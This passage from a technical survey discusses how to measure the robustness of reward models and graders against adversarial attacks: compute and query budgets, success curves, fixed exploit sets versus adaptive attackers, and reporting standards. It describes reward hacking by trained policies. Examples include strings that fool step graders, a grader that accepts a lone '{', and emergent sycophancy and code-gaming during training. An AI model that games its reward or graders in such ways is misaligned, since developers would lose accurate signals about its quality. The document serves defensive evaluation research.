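$$\text{FLOPs}\approx 2NL.$$

A backward pass costs about twice as much. The count doesn't depend on which processor runs the attack, whereas hours do.

Counting only queries leaves out much of the computation in their gradient attack. Before each query, the attack chooses a new version of its prompt by computing a gradient and testing 128 candidates, which together take about as much compute as 131 forward passes. Over ten queries, that adds up to more than 1,300 forward passes' worth of compute that an attack using ready-made templates doesn't use.

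Measuring attack budgets in FLOPs can make a larger model look more robust just because each pass through it takes more computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the gradient attack needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% success on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as on the 0.5-billion-parameter version, and they conclude that the larger model is more resistant. But each pass through the larger model takes about 15 times as much computation, so size alone could account for most of the increase. A very large reward model could look robust for the same reason. Testers who compare reward models of different sizes should report queries as well as FLOPs.

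### Converting the cases

| Attack | Effort to build the attacker | Effort per test prompt | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak search with 392 tries | Training a scoring model | 392 samples | 5.0 nats, with a caveat |
| TextFooler | None | 50 or 100 candidates | Not convertible |
| Short-string runs | 76,800 verdicts, after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples | One response | Not convertible |
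| TOMPA | 512 scores per training step | 8 responses of up to 2,048 tokens | Not convertible |
| Adv-RM | 192 A100 GPU-hours | 4 responses | Not convertible |
| Gradient search on step graders | 16,000 passes per string | None | Not convertible |

The 5.0 nats for the search described by Chouldechova and colleagues comes from the best-of-n formula, which assumes that all samples come from one starting policy. This search drew eight samples at each of 49 settings, so the figure applies only to an ordinary best-of-392 search, for which it is an upper bound.

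The same formula doesn't apply to the 76,800 responses in a short-string run, so it would be wrong to convert them to 10.2 nats. Best-of-n draws all its samples from an unchanged policy and keeps one, whereas the policy in this run spread its responses over many prompts and changed after every step. How far a trained policy has moved has to be measured.

Training steps can be converted to queries if the paper gives the batch size. Each step used 256 verdicts in the short-string runs and 512 scores in TOMPA, so 300 short-string steps use as many queries as 150 TOMPA steps. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* doesn't state the total number of steps, but its first version described about 800,000 responses, which would be about 1,560 steps at 512 responses per step.

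The same number of queries can provide very different amounts of useful feedback. In the main runs of *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, each pattern that became an exploit had already appeared in 234 to 804 rewarded responses. Most of the other verdicts gave the policy no information about that pattern. Rewarded exploits might be a better unit than queries for comparing such runs, but a tester can count them only for patterns that a detector recognizes.

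Tiwari and colleagues ran their gradient search for 1,000 rounds on eight solutions. If each round used all eight, the search made 8,000 forward and 8,000 backward passes to produce one string, which can then be attached to new solutions without further search. Fixed exploit sets can also be reused this way, but much of the work of building them is done by people, and hours such as those lawyers spent on RewardHackBench can't be converted to FLOPs.

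Adv-RM's GPU-hours don't convert to queries without the number of training steps, but a rough comparison with TOMPA is possible in FLOPs. An A100 can perform at most about 312 trillion operations per second at the precision usual for training, so 192 hours allow at most $2.2\times10^{20}$ operations. For TOMPA, each response requires one forward pass to write it, one to score it, and about three passes' worth of work to update the attacker. The attacker and the reward model each have about 8 billion parameters, so a response of 2,048 tokens costs

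$$5\times2\times(8\times10^{9})\times2{,}048\approx1.6\times10^{14}\ \text{operations}.$$

For 800,000 responses, the total is about $1.3\times10^{20}$. This estimate leaves out the prompts and assumes that every response reached the maximum length. The Adv-RM figure assumes that processors ran at full speed, which they never do. The two attacks therefore probably used compute of the same order of magnitude, but the figures are too rough to show which used less.

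### Success as a function of budget

A success rate at one budget is one point on a curve. To draw the curve, a tester records how much effort it takes to find the first exploit for each prompt, then plots the share of prompts exploited against the effort spent. The budget needed for 50% success summarizes the curve in one number. If the attack does not reach 50% during testing, that number is larger than the largest budget tested.

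This invented example compares two reward models under repeated independent tries. Each try against reward model A succeeds with probability 20% on two-fifths of the prompts and 0.1% on the rest. Each try against reward model B succeeds with probability 2% on every prompt.

| Tries per prompt | Success against A | Success against B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 2% |
| 10 | 36% | 18% |
| 30 | 42% | 45% |
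| 100 | 46% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 78% | over 99.9% |

B looks more robust up to 26 tries, and A looks more robust from 27 onwards. The attacker needs 183 tries to reach 50% success against A but 35 against B. A tester with a budget of ten tries would wrongly recommend B to a developer who is about to draw hundreds of samples.

Changing the unit from queries to computation can reverse the ranking again. Reaching 50% success takes 183 queries against A and 35 against B, so A is more robust measured by queries. But if B has ten times as many parameters as A, each score from B takes ten times as much computation, and 35 queries to B use as much as 350 queries to A. B is then more robust measured by computation. A policy in training gets a fixed number of scores per step regardless of the computation each one takes, so the query count is the better guide for a developer.

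Ehghaghi and colleagues found a real crossing between two chat models, Qwen3-4B and a version retrained for safety called SafeRL. Their attacker was a language model that rewrote its prompt after each failure. With little computation, it succeeded less often against the original model. With more, it succeeded less often against SafeRL. Two other attacks gave different pictures:

| Attack | Success within ten steps, original | Success within ten steps, SafeRL | TFLOPs for 50%, original | TFLOPs for 50%, SafeRL |
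|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by a language model | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Ready-made templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| Gradient search | 36% | 67% | Not reached | 189.0 |

A TFLOP is a trillion operations. These totals are hard to reconcile with the paper's formula. By that formula, one call to its judge should use about 29 TFLOPs, which is more than the total reported for reaching 50% success with the templates. The success rates don't depend on these compute totals, and they show that safety training helped against rewriting and hurt against gradient search.

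The 50% budget also cannot distinguish between attacks that never reach 50% success. Against an earlier stage of another model, Tulu 3, gradient search succeeded on 31% of requests and rewriting on 42%, so both have an infinite 50% budget, even though rewriting gained about seven times as much success per operation. A report should therefore include the final success rate beside the 50% budget.

Testers also need to say whether the budget is a limit or an average. Ehghaghi and colleagues stop an attack at its first success and plot the average effort spent. With a limit of ten tries, if half the prompts succeed on the first try and the rest never succeed, the average is 5.5 tries. Stopping early is simple when a judge already checks every response. Against a reward model, testers must check gold quality after each high score, which may cost more than the attack if people do the checking.

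### Dividing a budget among several attacks

Researchers studying image classifiers have gone further in controlling budgets. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) counts every forward or backward pass through the target as one query. Its attacks look for the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier mislabel it. Each attack can use up to 1,000 queries per image, and the researchers choose how to divide a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries among many attacks.

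The method first runs every attack in the pool to its limit and records the smallest successful change that any of them finds for each image. A greedy procedure then builds a combination of attacks that approaches these best-known results with fewer queries. At each step, it calculates how much closer extra queries for each attack would bring the combination to those results, divides that gain by the number of queries added, and makes the addition with the highest ratio. Some attacks end up with only 100 or 200 queries because searching further with them rarely helps. The resulting combinations worked almost as well on 13 classifiers that were not used to choose them.

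The budget can vary even when the list of attacks is fixed. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks on image classifiers, used from 192 to 7,006 queries on those 13 classifiers, and the fewest on the classifiers that broke most easily.

Rankings in this study hardly depended on the query budget. In six of eight comparisons, the classifiers ranked in the same order at all three budgets. The rankings did depend on how much the attacker could change the image. In one comparison of 20 classifiers, 17 moved by at least five places as that limit varied. Changing the query budget can therefore change the rankings but doesn't always, and the three budgets tested may all have been large enough for the rankings to settle. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) found that attacks on image classifiers differed most at low budgets.

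Scionis and colleagues also describe a way to stop a test early. More queries can only reveal more weaknesses, so if a new classifier does worse after 4,000 queries than an old one did after 12,000, the tester can reject it at once. This also works for reward models if the success rate counts any exploit among all the tries and both models are tested on the same prompts. It fails if the rate is based on the response with the highest proxy score, because extra tries can lower that rate.

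The pool in *Adversarial Frontiers* contains only gradient attacks, so applying the method to reward models would also require adding resampling and trained policies. The greedy procedure would then have to account for the compute needed to build these attacks, which a count of passes per image doesn't include.

### Access, search and aim

Tiwari and colleagues classify attackers by access, and a tester can also classify them by search method and aim. An attacker that seeks ordinary reward tries to raise the score regardless of the response's quality, while one that seeks explicit exploitation works under conditions that make a high-scoring response likely to be poor.

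| Attack | Access to the target | Search | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-breaking edits to solutions | None | Fixed edits | Explicit exploitation |
| Best-of-n sampling | Scores | Resampling | Ordinary reward |
| TextFooler | Scores | Word swaps selected by score | Ordinary reward |
| Strings added to flawed solutions | Gradients | Gradient search | Explicit exploitation |
| Policies in the short-string runs | YES or NO verdicts | Trained policy | Ordinary reward |
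| TOMPA | Scores | Trained policy | Explicit exploitation |
| Adv-RM | Scores, plus a second reward model's scores | Trained policy | Explicit exploitation |

TOMPA trains only on the reward model's score, but it belongs with the explicit attacks because its scrambling makes every response worthless. Adv-RM achieves the same effect with its second reward model, and the gradient search does so by starting from solutions that are already wrong.

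What a success rate can predict depends on whether the optimization was meant to exploit the reward model. If an ordinary training run produces exploits, a developer who repeats the run should expect similar ones. If only an explicit attack finds them, the exploits exist, but ordinary training may not reach them. If neither finds any, the explicit attack's failure is stronger evidence of robustness, provided it had a comparable budget.

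Greater access doesn't always make an attacker stronger. The gradient search failed on the Qwen step grader, but a policy with access only to scores fooled the grader completely. In the SafeRL tests, gradient search was the only one of the three attacks that used the weights, yet it was the weakest on both models. It ran for only ten steps, so a larger budget might change the order. Testers should therefore treat each combination of access and search method as a separate test.

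### Why size is a poor measure of strength

Adv-RM's attacker had 8 billion parameters, and human judges found that it succeeded 79% of the time against Nemotron 340B, a reward model more than 40 times its size. It made up for the difference by training directly on the target's scores and using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as a guide to quality. Its task was also easier than the target's, because an attacker needs to find only one kind of response that the reward model overrates, while the reward model has to score every kind sensibly.

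Attackers that don't train on the target depend much more on general ability. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target chat models. They removed the attackers' tendency to refuse, then gave them instructions for jailbreaking and up to 25 tries per request. They measured general ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. For an attacker with score $a$, a target with score $t$ and a success rate $s$, their median fitted curve is

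$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s}=1.73\left(\ln\frac{a}{1-a}-\ln\frac{t}{1-t}\right)-0.79.$$

By this formula, an attacker with the same score as its target succeeds on about 31% of requests. An attacker scoring 62%, about the best in the study, would succeed 68% of the time against a target scoring 40% and 9% against one scoring 80%.

The curve has exceptions. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of their safety training. Panfilov and colleagues also warn that training a weak model to attack could make it a much stronger attacker than its benchmark score suggests. Adv-RM did this, so the formula shouldn't be applied to it or to any policy trained on a reward model's scores.

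The choice of benchmark also matters when matching attackers. In the jailbreak study, success correlated most strongly with the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, perhaps because the attacks rely on persuasion. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) compared several attackers on one defender, Gemini 4 Argon, and gave them all the same stored strategies. Their success mostly tracked scores on ExploitBench, which tests skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Neither benchmark measures skill at finding responses that a reward model overrates, so a tester would have to check that a benchmark predicts this skill before using it to match attackers.

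In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of policy size when policies do train on a grader's scores. They trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini to check each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by the grader that three stronger judges all rejected. This share began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for all three policies.

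The grader mattered far more than the policy's size. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter policy with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21% and didn't rise. The share covers only newly credited criteria, so the larger policies may still have differed in reward gained or answer quality. All three policies also came from one model family. Still, the result fits the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which policy size had little effect on when gold quality peaked.

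Training on the target's scores may explain why size matters less here. A prompted attacker has to guess what will work from general knowledge, while a trained one learns it from thousands of scores. If so, the number of scores an attacker has trained on measures its strength better than its parameter count does, at least among policies that can already write fluent responses.

### A fixed attacker or one that grows with the target

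A tester who follows reward models over several years can keep using one attacker or replace it as better models appear. An invented example shows how the choice affects the result. An old and a new attacker, with equal budgets, each attack an old and a new reward model:

| | Old reward model | New reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacker | 60% | 30% |
| New attacker | 80% | 60% |

The old attacker succeeds half as often against the new reward model as it did against the old one. When each reward model is tested against the attacker of its own generation, the success rate is 60% both times. The new reward model is harder to exploit, but attackers have improved just as fast, so a developer who trains new policies faces the same risk as before.

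Using the same attacker isolates the effect of changing the reward model, so it suits comparing two current reward models or testing a repair. If the attacker trains against its target, the tester should keep the starting model, training method and budget the same, then train a new attacker against each reward model. Reusing an attacker already trained against one reward model would instead test whether its attacks transfer to the other.

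A fixed attacker becomes less informative as its targets improve. Panfilov and colleagues' curve predicts that the success rate of any prompted attacker of constant ability will fall towards zero, even if stronger attackers can still break those targets.

Scaling the attacker measures whether a reward model is good enough for its current use, but the tester has to decide what to scale. Matching parameter counts would have given Nemotron 340B an attacker with 340 billion parameters, although one with 8 billion was enough. Matching benchmark scores makes sense for prompted attackers, with the exceptions that Panfilov and colleagues found. For reward models, the most defensible choice is to match the attacker to the policy the developer intends to train. The attacker can start from that policy and receive at least as many scores as the planned training run will use.

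Testing all four combinations in the table takes more runs than either comparison alone, but it separates progress in reward models from progress in attackers. If the budget allows only three, the tester can leave out the new attacker on the old reward model, since nobody plans to use that reward model again. The remaining three show how much the new reward model improves on the old one against the old attacker, and how much of that improvement is lost against the new, stronger attacker.

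## Fixed exploit sets and adaptive attacks compared

Training an attacker against every reward model takes far more compute than scoring them all on one fixed exploit set. Both methods can only understate how often an attacker could succeed. That limitation of fixed sets is the main argument for adaptive attacks, but a badly run adaptive test can understate success even more than a fixed set does.

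### Any list gives a lower bound

For a reward model $R$ and a prompt $x$, let $s(a,x,R)$ equal 1 if attack $a$ produces an exploit and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be all the attacks that fit a given budget. The worst-case success rate is the share of prompts on which at least one of them succeeds:

$$W(R)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}s(a,x,R)\Big].$$

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define the robustness of image classifiers in much the same way, by the most damaging change an attacker could make to each image. A fixed set $L$ contains only some of the attacks in $\mathcal{A}$, and a maximum over part of a collection can't exceed the maximum over all of it. The fixed set's success rate is therefore a lower bound:

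$$F(R)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{a\in L}s(a,x,R)\Big]\le W(R).$$

This assumes that the gold-quality labels are right, since false successes can push a measured rate above the true worst case.

Lower bounds on two models' worst-case success rates are weak evidence about the difference between them. If a fixed set succeeds on 10% of prompts against reward model A and 30% against B, A's worst-case rate could be anywhere from 10% to 100%, and B's anywhere from 30% to 100%. The set's ranking is reliable only if it underestimates both rates by roughly the same amount.

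A fixed exploit set is likely to miss more exploits on models unlike those it was built from. *DecisionRobust* (2026) takes text edits found against one decision model, Jev, and tries them unchanged on five others. On about 50 sentiment classification examples, at least one edit succeeded on 73.5% of them against Jev and on 16.7% to 38.8% against the others. These figures count only edits that passed a check on the right answer. The five may be more robust, or the edits may suit Jev in particular, and only a new search against each of the five could show which.

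A fixed list of exploits also misses more of a model's weaknesses once the model has trained on that list. In tests of HARVE, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RM-Mistral on a mixture of general preference data and RewardHackBench pairs. Its score rose from 67.9% to 84.1% on the patterns they had targeted for repair but fell from 72.3% to 71.3% on the remaining patterns. A tester who had only the targeted patterns would have seen the attack success rate halve. A mixture with more general data raised the score on the remaining patterns to 78.6%, so the improvement need not be limited to the targeted patterns.

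### An adaptive attack gives a lower bound too

An attacker fitted to the reward model is only one member of $\mathcal{A}$, so its success rate can't exceed $W(R)$ either. How close it comes depends on the attacker's skill and budget. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal, because proving it means showing that no attack works. Nasr and colleagues likewise accept that a failed attack doesn't prove a defence is robust.

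An adaptive attack does not necessarily have a higher success rate than a fixed exploit set. Against one chat-model defence described earlier, a trained attacker did no better than ready-made templates. A tester should therefore run both and count a prompt as exploited if either succeeds. If the fixed set succeeds on 30% of prompts and the trained attacker on 40%, the combined rate is between 40% and 70%, depending on how many prompts both exploit.

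### One attacker per reward model, tested on all

An attacker-by-target matrix shows how much of a success rate comes from fitting the attack to the model. The tester trains one attacker against each reward model, then runs every attacker on every reward model. These rates are invented:

| Attacker trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **90%** | 32% | 5% |
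| B | 10% | **60%** | 35% |
| C | 10% | 48% | **75%** |
| Average of the two transferred attacks | 10% | 40% | 20% |

A looks the most robust under transferred attacks, followed by C and then B. The order reverses on the diagonal, where each attacker targets the model it trained on. A fixed set built from attacks on other models measures only transfer, so someone relying on it would choose A, even though A is the easiest of the three to exploit for an attacker that trains on it.

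The results in A's column suggest a flaw specific to A, because the attacker trained on A succeeds there nine times as often as the other attackers. B and C probably share a flaw, since attacks transfer between them in both directions, and reading the responses would confirm it. Low transfer is weaker evidence that a flaw is not shared, because an attacker trained on B uses whatever works best on B and may not exploit a flaw that B shares with A. That could explain why A's attacker succeeds on B 32% of the time while B's attacker rarely succeeds on A.

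The 48% in C's row is the share of all 100 prompts on which C's attacker succeeds against B, not the share of C's exploits that carry over to B. The same attacker succeeds against C on 75 prompts, so it succeeds against both models on between 23 and 48. Between 31% and 64% of the successes against C therefore carry over, and only prompt-by-prompt records can narrow the range.

The matrix also shows why reusing old attackers favours new models. If a developer adds reward model D and tests it with the three existing attackers, D faces only transferred attacks, while each older model has faced an attacker trained on it. The developer needs to train an attacker on D before ranking it with the others.

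Training the attackers takes most of the resources. Adv-RM uses 192 GPU-hours per attacker, so training three would take 576. Each attacker can then generate one set of responses for all the reward models to score. A response's gold quality doesn't depend on which model scores it, so people need to judge each response only once.

Bukharin and colleagues found little transfer of attacks among three public reward models. *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports much more transfer from one decision model, Jev, to eight others. With no further search, attacks found against Jev overturned between 34.0% and 51.7% of each model's correct decisions. One family of attacks, which includes flawed reasoning, succeeded more often against five of those models (73.4% to 90.9%) than against Jev itself (67.5%), so an existing attack can be a severe test of a model it was not made for.

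### Direct and borrowed evidence

Some of the evidence for adaptive testing concerns reward models and graders directly, and some comes from defences of chat models.

| Source | Finding | Bearing on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward models and graders** | | |
| Bukharin and colleagues | Human judges put Adv-RM's success at 79–100% and TextFooler's at 13–20% | A general-purpose attack understates weakness |
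| *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* | Random strings succeeded 0–1% of the time, trained attackers 93–100% | Untargeted text understates weakness |
| *Which Loopholes Get Found?* | One grader accepted "{" on 85% of problems and almost no other listed string | A list can miss the one exploit that matters |
| Tiwari and colleagues | A gradient search failed on a step grader that a trained policy fooled completely | An adaptive test can understate weakness too |
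| **Chat-model defences** | | |
| Nasr and colleagues | Most reported success rates near zero rose to about 90% or more | Fixed tests understate weakness |
| Peng and colleagues | Fixed and trained attacks ranked four model versions alike | A fixed test can still rank correctly |
| Shah and colleagues | Two defences of one model changed places | A fixed test can also rank wrongly |

There is strong direct evidence that weak or ready-made attacks underestimate how vulnerable models are. The evidence that fixed sets rank reward models wrongly is much weaker, since the clearest reversal comes from a chat model. TextFooler isn't a fixed set either, because it uses the target's score to choose among possible edits. None of these studies tested the ranking claim by running both a fixed exploit set and newly trained attackers against the same whole-answer reward models and counting successes under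 one rule.

### When every attack succeeds

When adaptive success rates all approach 100%, as TOMPA's did, they no longer distinguish one reward model from another, but curves of success against attack budget still can. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* plots success during training for one attacker, and the same curve for each target reward model would show which one the attacker fooled earliest in training.

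Carlini and colleagues recommended such curves for image classifiers and advised extending them until the attack always succeeds. That endpoint exists for images because an attacker with no limits can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. It may not exist for reward models, because an exploit has to remain a poor response however long the search lasts, and a perfect reward model would have no exploits. For reward models, the curve should instead extend at least to the budget of the developer's planned training run.

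### Equal budgets and equal tuning

If every reward model faces a different attacker, differences in success rate may come from the attackers rather than the models. Running one standard attack with the same settings on every model may also be unfair, because Carlini and colleagues warn that researchers tuned existing attacks on existing targets, so the default settings may work badly on a new one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke the 13 image-classifier defences mentioned earlier and reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that no single strategy would have been enough for all of them. They concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and always need tuning to the defence.

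A fair ranking therefore needs equal tuning as well as equal budgets, even if the best settings differ between targets. The tester should try the same number of settings on each target and choose among them using prompts kept out of the final test.

Unequal tuning can make two equally weak reward models appear to differ. Suppose each training run against either model produces an attacker that succeeds 40% or 70% of the time, with equal probability. A tester who trains once expects a success rate of 55%, while a tester who trains three times and keeps the best attacker expects about 66%.

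Adv-RM has a further complication because its attacker uses a second reward model to help identify low-quality responses. Bukharin and colleagues used Llama-Nemotron 70B in that role when they attacked the other two public models. Llama-Nemotron 70B couldn't be used to check its own scores, so they used an in-house model when they attacked it. Differences in success rates between the targets may therefore partly reflect the quality of the second model. Using one reward model from outside the comparison for all three attacks would remove this confound.

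Someone deciding whether a single reward model is safe to use should try whatever seems most likely to break it, as Nasr and colleagues did, rather than aim for equal tuning. They shouldn't use the resulting rate to rank models.

### Telling a failed attack from a robust reward model

A low success rate may reflect a broken attack rather than a strong defence. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes an image-classifier defence whose original evaluation had this problem. A standard attack on images of handwritten digits succeeded 20% of the time with a distortion limit of 0.75, but less than 10% of the time with a limit of 1.0. The true success rate can't fall as the limit loosens, because anything allowed under the tighter limit is also allowed under the looser one. A better attack then succeeded 92% of the time with a distortion of 0.25.

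Four checks, mostly adapted from Carlini and colleagues' advice for image classifiers, would catch many such failures in tests of reward models:

1. **Attack a model with a known flaw.** For *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin built a grader that accepted every answer without a box around it. The policy began exploiting it at step 150, after about 300 accepted responses. This confirms that the training can exploit a very broad flaw. A harder check would plant narrower ones, such as a bonus for a phrase that the starting policy writes once in a thousand or once in a million responses, and report the rarest one the attacker finds.
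2. **Drop the requirement that responses be poor.** An attacker that writes ordinary text should then reach high proxy scores by giving good answers. If it can't, the search is failing for reasons unrelated to robustness.
3. **Double the budget.** If the success rate rises noticeably, the attack had not finished improving, and the earlier rate was too low.
4. **Compare with weaker attacks on each prompt.** Random search, a ready-made list and attackers trained on other reward models should rarely succeed where the fitted attacker fails. When they do, the fitted attacker is missing exploits within its reach.

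The gradient search on the Qwen step grader would have failed the fourth check, because adding no string worked better than adding the best string the search found.

Carlini and colleagues stress that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that some useless defences would pass every item. An attacker that passes these four checks may still miss exploits that only another kind of search would find.

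### Forecasting one training run

A developer planning one training run may care more about what that policy will exploit than about the worst case. A fixed list of exploits can show this better than a worst-case search if the tester weights each exploit by how often the policy writes it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* calculated exposure scores this way, and they identified the first exploit in the main runs. Its threshold of 1.92 expected rewarded responses per step also correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of nine runs on three graders that were not used to set the threshold. A worst-case search could have reported rates near 100% for several of those graders without showing which exploit would come first.

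The forecast holds only for the starting policy and the listed exploits, and training can change how often a policy tries each of them. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained a policy to game coding tasks, and its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, rose from 36.2% to 58.7% even though training did not reward sycophancy. Training another policy on sycophancy, without rewarding it for gaming code, raised its rate of gaming code from 4.2% to 28.3%.

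The weighted list and the adaptive attack measure different things, so a developer with enough compute should run both and repeat them after every repair. Repeating them means measuring the policy's propensities again and training a new attacker against the repaired model. The old attacker is still useful for checking that the repair removed the exploits it targeted. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing with the same attack used in training is likely to overestimate robustness, and that several nearly identical attacks add little. At least one new attacker should therefore use a different search method.

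### What a report should state

Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their released code. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, calls for reports of reward hacking to state the unit of analysis, the number of independent runs, the rule for what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists after developers close the loophole. The table adapts these requirements to attacks on reward models, with invented example entries.

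| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Model version, prompt template, rule for combining any step scores |
| Prompts | 200 questions from a public set, none used to train or tune the attacker |
| Counting rule | Proxy score above the median of 16 ordinary responses, and a wrong final answer |
| Judge error | Rates of missed and false exploits for this target and this attack, from 150 human labels |
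| Aggregation rule | A prompt counts if any of four responses is an exploit |
| Noise floor | 3 of 200 prompts, with four responses each from the untrained policy |
| Attacker | Starting model, access to scores only, training method, trained directly on this target |
| Budget | 300,000 scores in training, then four responses per prompt of up to 2,048 tokens |
| Tuning | Three settings tried on each target, with all results listed |
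| Attacker checks | 188 of 200 prompts on a model with a planted flaw; little change after doubling the budget |
| Result | 39, 46 and 52 of 200 prompts for three separately trained attackers, with success at five smaller budgets |
| Repairs | Success of the old attacker and of a new one after each repair |
| Released files | Code, attacker weights, and every response with its proxy score and gold quality |

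A record of individual responses lets another team recalculate the rate under a different threshold or aggregation rule. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because existing logs weren't detailed enough for this. A team can also score the saved responses with a new reward model and add that model's column of transferred rates to the matrix without retraining the old attackers.
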